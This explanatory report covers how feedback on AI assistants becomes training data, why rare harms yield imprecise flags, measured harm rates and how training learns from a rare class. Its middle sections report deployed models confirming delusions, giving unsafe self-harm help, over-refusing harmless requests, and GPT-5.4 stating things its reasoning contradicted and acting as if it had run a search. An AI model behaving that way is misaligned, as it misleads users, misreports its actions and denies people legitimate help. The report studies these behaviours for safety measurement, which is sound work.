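# Rare harmful examples in feedback data and what training learns from them

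## How feedback becomes training data, and why rarity matters

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep training their models on judgments of the models' responses. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, paid raters choose the better of two responses, and automatic classifiers score responses for safety. Developers call these judgments feedback and further training of an existing model fine-tuning. A small share of responses in everyday use are harmful or fail the user badly, and only some of those are labelled as bad. Feedback data may therefore contain few examples of the behaviour developers most want to remove, and some of those examples carry the wrong label.

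How rare harm is, how much of it gets flagged, and how often a flag is right are three different quantities that are easy to confuse. A flag here means any mark, by a user, a rater or a classifier, that a response is harmful. An assistant can produce very little harm and still attract mostly wrong flags, or attract flags that are nearly always right while most of the harm goes unflagged.

### From a chat to a dataset

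Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, and the assistant says yes. The reply is harmful because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding. Who notices the mistake determines whether the reply becomes a training example of what to avoid.

If a user presses thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy, under which the company stores the conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. Under a separate provision, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses to enforce the usage policy. A thumbs-down and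 a safety flag on the same reply can therefore help train different models, since the first is used to improve the assistant and the second to improve the detector.

If the user presses nothing, the next message may still carry information. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who wanted a yes-or-no answer and had to repeat the instruction. Its method compares the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or a piece of one) in its own reply with and without the user's complaint in view, and uses the difference as the training signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, mined follow-up messages from two collections of real chats and tested whether the content of a complaint helped more than just knowing that the user was displeased. It helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex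 ones. Neither the button nor the follow-up does much to flag the ibuprofen reply, since a user who believes it will probably say thank you and leave.

Paid raters might do better. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work that crowd workers do. The most detailed public account of such a process is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training of chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Daily traffic is far too large to use in full, so the team first removes conversations that fail privacy and safety filters, then drops prompts that closely resemble one another, then adjusts the mix so that, for instance, no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. Raters see the character's description, the conversation so far and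 the latest response or responses. They answer set questions about quality, rank two responses, or rewrite a poor one.

The safety filter runs before the raters start, so harmful responses that it flags are dropped and never reach the raters as examples of what to avoid. Safety examples come separately, from collections that Meta assembled internally. The share of harmful examples in a training set is therefore partly a choice. It can be well below or well above the base rate, which is the share of all responses that are truly harmful before anyone looks for them. Enrichment means deliberately raising the share of harmful examples in the training set by searching for them, sampling them more heavily or writing them.

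The remaining route is automated. A safety classifier scores each response and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Meta runs such classifiers on live conversations to block unsafe prompts and responses, and again when it samples traffic for training. A classifier can check every response, which no group of raters could do, but it checks so many harmless responses that even a small error rate means many get flagged by mistake.

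### What training does with the feedback

An assistant starts as a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text by training on a large corpus. Developers then apply some mixture of the methods below, each of which uses feedback differently.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses by raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with training on preferences, which works on whole responses and also shows a model what to avoid. Feedback enters supervised fine-tuning mainly through the choice of examples. Nie and colleagues, for instance, generate several responses to a real user's prompt, score them, and keep the best one only if it clears a minimum score. If a harmful response scores highest and clears that minimum, the model is trained to reproduce it.

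A reward model is a separate model that learns from feedback to score responses, and its scores then guide further training. It usually learns from paired comparisons. The standard model of these comparisons, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry and described in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Only differences between scores count, so a comparison of two harmless replies about headaches provides little information about blood thinners. Learning about blood thinners requires pairs in which one reply is dangerous and the other is not. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, uses the same pairs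 to adjust the assistant itself, without a separate reward model.

Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down label applies to a single response, with no second response to compare it with. The KTO method can train on such labels. It takes the ratio of the model's current probability of producing a response to its probability before this stage of training, then raises that ratio for desirable responses and lowers it for undesirable ones. The two kinds of label can carry different weights, which matters when one far outnumbers the other (class imbalance). Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO still did better than with DPO on the full pairs. That is encouraging about imbalance in general, but in a deployed assistant's feedback the undesirable examples are the scarce ones.

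Nie and colleagues at Meta handled single reactions differently. They trained classifiers to predict whether a user would react to a response in a given way, with a target of 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 otherwise. In a model of thumbs-down clicks, the ibuprofen reply that nobody complained about therefore gets a 0, just as a good reply would. The team tried five such signals, including thumbs-down, and kept two for selecting training examples, both favourable: a thumbs-up and the user continuing the conversation.

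In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and an update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, where the signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response, and notes that their relative weighting shapes the result. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting too far from the starting model, because training on the reward alone can damage other qualities, such as grammar.

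The reliability of a score depends on where it comes from. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check a response against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that recent work has turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model judges one at a time. The training then depends heavily on the quality of that judge. Deciding whether a response is harmful is mostly an open-ended task. If a reward model scores one type of harmful response too high, it will do so for every such response the assistant writes during training, so the error extends well beyond the examples that people labelled.

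All this can happen quickly. Meta went through 15 versions of its model between January 2024 and April 2025. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the coding company Cursor takes about five hours to go from collecting users' reactions to releasing new weights.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 responses and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector, meaning a classifier with its threshold already set, flags 90 of the 100, so its recall (the share of harmful responses it flags) is 90%. It also flags 1% of the harmless responses, which is its false positive rate. The right-hand column shows results for the same detector on traffic in which 10% of responses are harmful.

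| | Calculation | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful responses (positives) | base rate × 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmless responses (negatives) | the remainder | 99,900 | 90,000 |
| Correct flags | 90% of positives | 90 | 9,000 |
| Missed harms | 10% of positives | 10 | 1,000 |
| False flags | 1% of negatives | 999 | 900 |
| All flags | correct + false | 1,089 | 9,900 |
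| Precision | correct flags ÷ all flags | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| Harmful share of unflagged responses | missed harms ÷ all unflagged | 0.01% | 1.1% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. At the low base rate it is about 8%, so eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, while at the high base rate ten of every eleven are right. The same detector produces both results, because at the high base rate there are far more harmful responses to find and slightly fewer harmless ones to flag by mistake. On a test set that is half harmful, its precision would be 99%, so results on balanced test sets are a poor guide to how reliable flags are in live traffic.

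The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rearranges this calculation to make the difficulty plainer. The paper is about tools that predict violent re-offending before trial, but the same arithmetic applies here. The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 90 for the detector above. Before a flag, the odds that a response is harmful are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, giving 90 to 999. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the likelihood ratio has to reach 9 at a base rate of 10%, 99 at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%. With recall held at 90%, reaching 999 requires cutting the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

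Better calibration does not solve this problem. A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the event occurs, and developers can often improve calibration by rescaling the scores. But Pollanen proves that rescaling which keeps the scores in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold unchanged. If a calibrated classifier gives each flagged response an 8% chance of being harmful, about 8% of those responses will be harmful, but the score does not show which ones. Unlike rescaling, a stricter threshold produces fewer false flags, but also misses more harm.

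Overall accuracy hides the problem. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns about the trivial classifier that always predicts the common class. In the example above, a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of responses correctly, while the detector that finds 90 of the 100 harms classifies 99.0% correctly.

The effect also appears in tools that people might deploy. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of systems that look for fabricated references in papers, estimates how many of their flags would be correct if 2% of references were fabricated. At that rate, about 24 of every 25 references flagged by the language model GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. Even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each fabricated reference it caught, at base rates of 1–2%. The true base rate is uncertain, so these figures are projections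 from measured error rates rather than counts from real use.

User flags can also fail by missing harmful responses. OpenAI writes in its account of its feedback data that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This is a loose claim about precision, since users may flag an answer for being tedious instead of harmful. It would still be true if users overlooked nearly every harmful response. How often they do needs to be measured in deployed assistants.

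A training set built from the detector's output at the low base rate would contain 90 correctly flagged harms among 100,000 responses. So few examples might be averaged out and leave the model unchanged, or they might affect it more than their number suggests. Their effect depends on the mathematics of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

The 999 false flags are label noise, meaning errors in the labels a model trains on, and they outnumber the correct flags eleven to one. If they fall on harmless responses that resemble harmful ones, such as answers to ordinary questions about medicines, the assistant may learn to decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

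The detector also missed some harmful responses, 10 at the low base rate and 1,000 at the high one. Nothing distinguishes them from the other unflagged responses. If a developer treats the absence of a flag as approval, the model might learn them as good behaviour, but whether it does is an open question.

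## How often harm occurs in deployed assistants, and how often users flag it

Published figures for deployed assistants range from a few bad responses in 100,000 to one in five health conversations. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted.

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of a crisis. About 0.01% of messages pointed to possible psychosis or mania, 0.05% to suicidal thinking and 0.03% to heightened emotional attachment to the assistant. A person who mentions suicide may get an excellent reply, so these figures are not rates of harm. The base rate of harmful responses would be the share of such messages multiplied by the share of them that ChatGPT handles badly. OpenAI reported how much its failure rate had fallen but did not publish the rate itself.

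The estimates also depend on the detector. OpenAI tolerates some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the true rate is 0.01%, a detector that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.01% of other messages will flag 0.019% of all messages, nearly double the true rate.

A later OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), counts bad responses directly. The researchers sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a GPT-5 model to grade responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, they found 3.7 responses per 100,000 that gave unsafe help with self-harm and 110 per 100,000 with disallowed sexual content. The most common failure, at 322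 per 100,000, was presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI train on their chats, and excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files.

These rates also change over time. The rate of responses that supported extremism rose from 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. Rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next.

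Rates are much higher when only conversations on a risky topic are counted. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge scored the safety of responses in 15,555 health conversations from 1 to 7, and each conversation took the score of its worst response. About 22% of the health conversations scored 3 or below and were counted as high-risk. These high-risk conversations made up 1.7% of all the conversations the volunteers donated.

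The judge then scored the same responses again with a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier chats, and the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. The ibuprofen reply would be an example if the user had mentioned the blood thinner a week earlier, since a judge who saw only the headache question would probably pass it. The check on the judge was limited. One author read a sample and found a concrete fault in all 128 conversations labeled high-risk, but no clinician graded the conversations, and nobody looked for harms the judge had missed.

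The main measurement for Claude comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers. They found severe "reality distortion potential", such as Claude confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations.

| What the researchers counted | Unit | Rate | Source and period |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania in the user | Message | 0.01% | OpenAI, Oct 2025 |
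| Possible psychosis or mania in the user | User, per week | 0.07% | OpenAI, Oct 2025 |
| Signs of suicidal thinking or intent | Message | 0.05% | OpenAI, Oct 2025 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | User, per week | 0.15% | OpenAI, Oct 2025 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | Response | 0.0037% | Williams and colleagues, Mar 2026 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | Response | 0.0052% | Williams and colleagues, Mar 2026 |
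| Severe reality distortion potential | Conversation | 0.076% | Sharma and colleagues, Dec 2025 |
| High-risk health advice | Health conversation | 22% | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2022–26 |
| At least one high-risk health conversation | User, by country | 52–62% | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2022–26 |

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to form less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. The team could rarely tell from a transcript what a user values, so they mostly rated the *potential* for each outcome. Value judgment distortion potential covers users who hand their moral judgments over to Claude, and action distortion potential covers those who hand over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner Claude's messages word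 for word.

The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened them first. It discarded conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as coding help, and those where the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233, or 7.35%. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of disempowerment potential and on four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the harm had happened. Finally, the models summarized and grouped the conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

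According to Anthropic's summary, severe reality distortion potential occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe value judgment distortion potential in 1 in 2,100, and severe action distortion potential in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. Those two figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets sending a message may never return to the chat to say so.

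Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An assistant that behaved the same way but had fewer programmers among its users would therefore have a higher overall rate.

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, in a sample that deliberately over-represented severe cases. Opus matched 74% of the 350 labels exactly and was within one step on 96%, but moderate and severe are only one step apart. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screener discarded 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

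False positives are a bigger worry. The 0.076% figure corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those that reached Opus. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the conversations it received as "severe", its errors alone could produce the entire figure, and 50 labelled conversations are too few to rule out an error rate that low. The summaries describe recognizable severe cases, such as Claude repeatedly confirming that a user was the target of a conspiracy, so errors are unlikely to account for the whole figure. But Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

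### How users rated these conversations

The team ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment.

For this type of harm, a thumbs-down is worse than an uninformative flag, because disempowering conversations are a smaller share of the conversations with a thumbs-down than of all rated conversations. The likelihood ratio from the previous section is therefore below 1.

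Ratings fell below average where the transcript showed that a user's actions or value judgments had been distorted. The signs of this often included regret. Ratings did not fall where users had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it, presumably because these users, like the one who trusts the ibuprofen reply, saw nothing to complain about. The result for value judgments is less reliable than the one for actions because the researchers had found no true example to use when they tuned that classifier.

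The ratings also call for caution because each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better reply. Anthropic notes that people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. The two samples seem to differ a lot, since the screener kept about 22% of the rated conversations but only 7% of ordinary traffic.

Most importantly for training, the study does not measure recall, the share of harmful conversations that users flag with a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many harmful conversations get any rating, which is needed to calculate it. For example, if users rated one conversation in 100 and a fifth of those ratings were thumbs-down, they would flag 0.2% of harmful conversations that they disliked only as much as any others. They would flag an even smaller share of harmful conversations that they liked.

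The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, especially after May 2025. Claude or its users may have changed. The share could also have risen without the harm becoming more common, because as models make fewer plain mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, and everything else becomes a larger share of the feedback.

Companies rarely train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between responses. Opus wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the team kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each conversation, and Opus marked the disempowering ones. The team used a standard preference model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the highest-scoring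 of N replies, so a larger N selects more strongly for high scores.

Selecting more strongly for the preference model's scores did not change the rate of disempowering replies by much. Users' ratings favoured these replies, but the preference model neither favoured nor penalised them much. The prompts were artificial, and Opus sometimes marked near-identical replies differently, which could hide a real effect. The test also covered only selection among replies Sonnet had already written, so it does not show the effect of training Sonnet on the preference model's scores.

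### Why tests on hard cases give different numbers

OpenAI's October 2025 report accompanied an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The company measured the improvement in three ways. The table shows the reduction in responses that did not meet OpenAI's standards, with the automated scores converted from pass rates.

| Area | Production traffic | Clinicians grading hard cases | Automated tests on hard cases |
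|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and related | 65% | 39% | 89% (from 73% failing to 8%) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) |

The columns use different baselines as well as different conversations. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which tends to make differences between models harder to see. These results therefore don't give a single estimate of how much safer the update was.

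OpenAI deliberately builds its tests from conversations that are likely to draw out a bad response, because a random sample of ordinary size would contain too few relevant messages to measure much. If 0.05% of messages involve suicidal thinking, for example, a random sample of 1,000 will contain an average of 0.5 such messages. Harder tests are also needed because a test that models already pass perfectly can't measure further progress.

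According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the test sets around cases that its existing models were handling poorly. Those models' low scores therefore partly reflect how the cases were chosen, and some of the apparent improvement may come from the new model failing on different cases. On the addendum's own self-harm tests, failures fell by 47% for conversations about intent and 44% for requests for instructions, compared with 61% in the table above. OpenAI says that error rates on these sets do not represent average traffic.

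Williams and colleagues found a large gap between GPT-5.4's rate of misbehavior in production and its results on "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in production |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
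| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4's failure rate on self-harm was about 350 times higher on the hard prompts than in production. Violence looked much worse than sexual content on the hard prompts, but sexual content was eight times as common as violence in production. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, yet it failed in both categories in production.

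Hard prompts were also poor at predicting whether a new model would be better or worse than the last. They predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues got 12 of 13 right by having the new model write the next response in real conversations with an older model. Their method sometimes fails too. For example, it predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the true rate was 35 per 100,000.

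### What finding no cases means

Suppose a developer checks *n* randomly chosen responses and finds no case of some harm. If the true rate is *r*, each response is free of the harm with probability 1 − *r*, and all *n* are free of it with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so the bound is ***r* ≈ 3/*n***.

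Statisticians call this the rule of three. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a query, uses the 90% version, 2.3/*n*, because an interval from zero to zero would overstate the certainty. The bound is an upper limit on the rate, so the harm may still occur. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an event with a true rate of 0.5% will be absent from about one in 150 samples of 1,000.

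If a sample of 1,000 responses contains no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000. That limit is higher than 19 of the 20 misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. Lowering it to 3.7 per 100,000, the model's rate for self-harm, would take about 81,000 responses with no misbehaviour. The same calculation applies to checks on classifiers. Even if Opus had made no false "severe" ratings among 50 harmless conversations, its false positive rate could still be as high as 6%.

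The calculation assumes that the developer would recognize every case. If the developer recognizes only a fraction *s* of cases, the bound becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). Suppose users report only one in 1,000 cases of some harm, and a million conversations pass without a complaint about it. The harm could still be present in up to 0.3% of conversations, the same bound as if someone had properly checked 1,000 conversations and found no cases.

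Williams and colleagues made a similar allowance when they searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the lowest rate they could rule out was about 0.003%, nearly seven times what 3/*n* would give. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

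### The harmful share of safety datasets

Public datasets for safety training contain a much larger share of harmful examples than live traffic does. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues labelled 30,207 question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe, and 57% were unsafe. That is about 750 times the rate of severe reality distortion potential in Claude conversations. The questions came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, and the answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. The definition of harm was also broad, since a pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, one of which included "controversial topics".

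The larger dataset released with *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) has 265,000 pairs. Language models wrote most of its prompts. They were given each of 19 categories of harm separately and told to vary the severity. The results of existing classifiers imply that about half of the test set is unsafe. For example, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 5% of the unsafe pairs, wrongly flagged 0.2% of the safe ones and classified 53% of all pairs correctly, which is possible only if the two groups are about equal in size.

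Researchers enrich datasets on this scale to reduce labelling costs. BeaverTails contains about 17,000 unsafe pairs. At a base rate of 0.076%, finding that many by random sampling would require labelling around 23 million conversations.

As with the detector in the previous section, precision on such data is a poor guide to precision on live traffic. Ji and colleagues' classifier had 91% precision, 94% recall and a 7.65% false positive rate on their test set. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.1%, only about one flag in 80 would be correct. Live traffic would probably contain fewer borderline cases, so the real false positive rate might be lower, but it would have to be far lower to bring precision back to 91%.

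### Weighting test failures by real prevalence

A developer could also keep the hard tests and correct their results afterwards. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates. They propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by how often that category comes up in real use:

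calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

The paper's example combines the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, with the prevalence of each topic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The figures below come from the paper's appendix because the main-text table swaps some of the values for sexual content and violence.

| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Prevalence in WildChat | Estimated exposure per 100,000 queries |
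|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

Refusal rates for violence and sexual content are close, but the estimated exposure differs almost tenfold. Estimated harm also depends on the number of users. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each responded inadequately in 12.5% of suicide-attempt scenarios. But they estimated a potential burden of harm 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because they assumed that 59% of the teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude.

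The formula is weak because it applies a failure rate from benchmark prompts to ordinary requests on the same topic, which are usually much easier. It also counts every non-refusal as a failure, even though a request that mentions violence may deserve an answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample and offer the numbers as rough indications of scale.

Williams and colleagues tested a related correction. For each category, they fitted the relationship between hard-prompt failures and production rates across three earlier models, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. The prediction was close for self-harm (4.5 per 100,000 against an actual 3.7), but it was half the true rate for sexual content and far too low for non-violent wrongdoing (0.7 against 11.4). Simulating deployment on real conversations gave closer estimates in six of nine categories.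 Weighting by prevalence would not have corrected the extremism estimate either, because GPT-5.4 failed none of those hard prompts and the weighted estimate would still have been zero.

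## What a loss function learns from a rare class

Several of the harms measured in deployed assistants occur in fewer than one response in 1,000. If a developer samples 100,000 responses at a base rate of 0.1%, and experts label every one correctly, the training set holds 100 harmful examples and 99,900 harmless ones. In a classifier, the harmless examples outweigh the harmful ones only at the start of training. The lasting difficulty is that 100 examples do not contain much information about harm.

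### The pull of 100 examples in 100,000

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(*q*) for each example, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A harmful response adds 0.69 to the loss if the model rated it 50% likely to be harmful, and 6.9 if the model rated it 0.1% likely.

Consider a model that ignores its input and always predicts 0.1%. With a threshold of 50% it never flags anything, so it is 99.9% accurate. Its average loss is

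0.001 × 6.908 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.008

A model that always predicts a 50% chance of harm has a loss of 0.69. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, always predicting 0.1% instead removes almost 99% of that loss, but neither model can tell a harmful response from a harmless one.

The gradient determines the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. A classifier converts a score, called a logit, into a probability *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) that an example is harmful. For each example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is *p* − *y*, the difference between the predicted probability and the label *y*, which is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one.

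| | Model predicts 50% for everything | Model predicts 0.1% for everything |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull of each harmful example | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Pull of each harmless example | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Total pull of 100 harmful examples | 50 | 99.9 |
| Total pull of 99,900 harmless examples | 49,950 | 99.9 |
| Harmful share of the total pull | 0.1% | 50% |
| Harmful share of the loss | 0.1% | 87% |

At the start, harmful examples supply 0.1% of the gradient, and training mostly lowers every score. Once the model has learned the base rate, each harmful example contributes 999 times as much to the gradient as a harmless one, so the two groups contribute equally in total.

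Those pulls cancel for the model's constant term, which sets its average prediction. They do not cancel for an input that differs between the groups. Suppose an input *x* measures how confidently a response recommends a medicine. The gradient on the parameter for *x* is the sum of (*p* − *y*) × *x* over all examples, which here comes to

99.9 × (average *x* of harmless examples − average *x* of harmful examples)

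Each group's average counts equally regardless of the group's size, but imbalance slows learning. The multiplier divided by the number of examples is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a balanced set, so plain gradient descent would learn the difference between the groups about 250 times more slowly at the same step size. Optimizers that rescale their steps can partly compensate.

Networks do seem to learn in this order. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proves that simple linear networks with a constant term first learn the average of the labels, ignoring the input. It also reports the same early stage in image-recognition networks and in people who spent three days learning to sort objects into categories. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reports a compatible result for gradient descent on unbalanced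 data, where training mostly improves the fit to the majority before it enters a zone that favours the minority.

Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tracked small networks as they trained on 30 imbalanced datasets in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*. Within three epochs (passes through the training data), the networks classified at least 99% of the common class correctly. On most of the datasets, recall on the rare class fell to 0% and the loss on rare examples rose. The researchers describe this as neglect of the rare class, but a model that was only learning the base rate would show the same pattern. The probability it assigned to the rare class would drop below 50% even for rare examples, so recall would fall to zero. If the rare class made up 0.1% of the data, the loss on each rare example would rise from 0.69 towards 6.9.

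The same arithmetic applies to an assistant trained to reproduce example responses. The gradient on the logit of each target token has size 1 minus the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.1 for a token given 90% probability and 0.99 for one given 1%. A harmful example that is out of character for the assistant therefore produces larger gradients than an ordinary one. Its influence is still limited, because cross-entropy is lowest when predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 0.1% of the examples are harmful and nothing in the prompts distinguishes them, the model should learn to give harmful responses about 0.1% of the time.

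### Why the number of distinct harmful examples still matters

In the experiments by Mustapha and colleagues, the networks eventually classified nearly all their training examples correctly, including the rare ones. Their recall on the rare class was generally much lower on new examples. They had memorized the rare examples without learning what the examples had in common.

Two exceptions help to separate the effect of a class making up a small share of the data from the effect of it having few examples. One dataset had 110 common examples for each rare one, but the network learned both classes equally well because they were so distinct. Another had a ratio of 111 to 1 but more than 1,290 rare examples, and its recall did not collapse early. Recall did collapse early on a dataset with a milder ratio of 36 to 1, probably because it had only seven rare examples.

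A hundred harmful responses are also spread over many kinds of harm. If dangerous advice about combining medicines makes up 1% of all harmful responses, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Increasing the gradient from these 100 examples would not teach the model about dangerous combinations if no example mentions them.

The political scientists King and Zeng (2001) showed in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, even in samples of thousands. Logistic regression is the simplest classifier of the kind described above, with a logit that is a weighted sum of the inputs. King and Zeng worked with 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war.

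Their explanation starts with where the model draws the boundary between war and peace. Hundreds of thousands of peaceful cases make it very clear how warlike a pair of countries can look while remaining at peace. But a handful of wars is too few to show well how peaceful a pair can look before it goes to war, because the least warlike case of war in a small sample usually looks more warlike than the least warlike case that could occur. The model therefore places the boundary too close to the wars and underestimates their probability.

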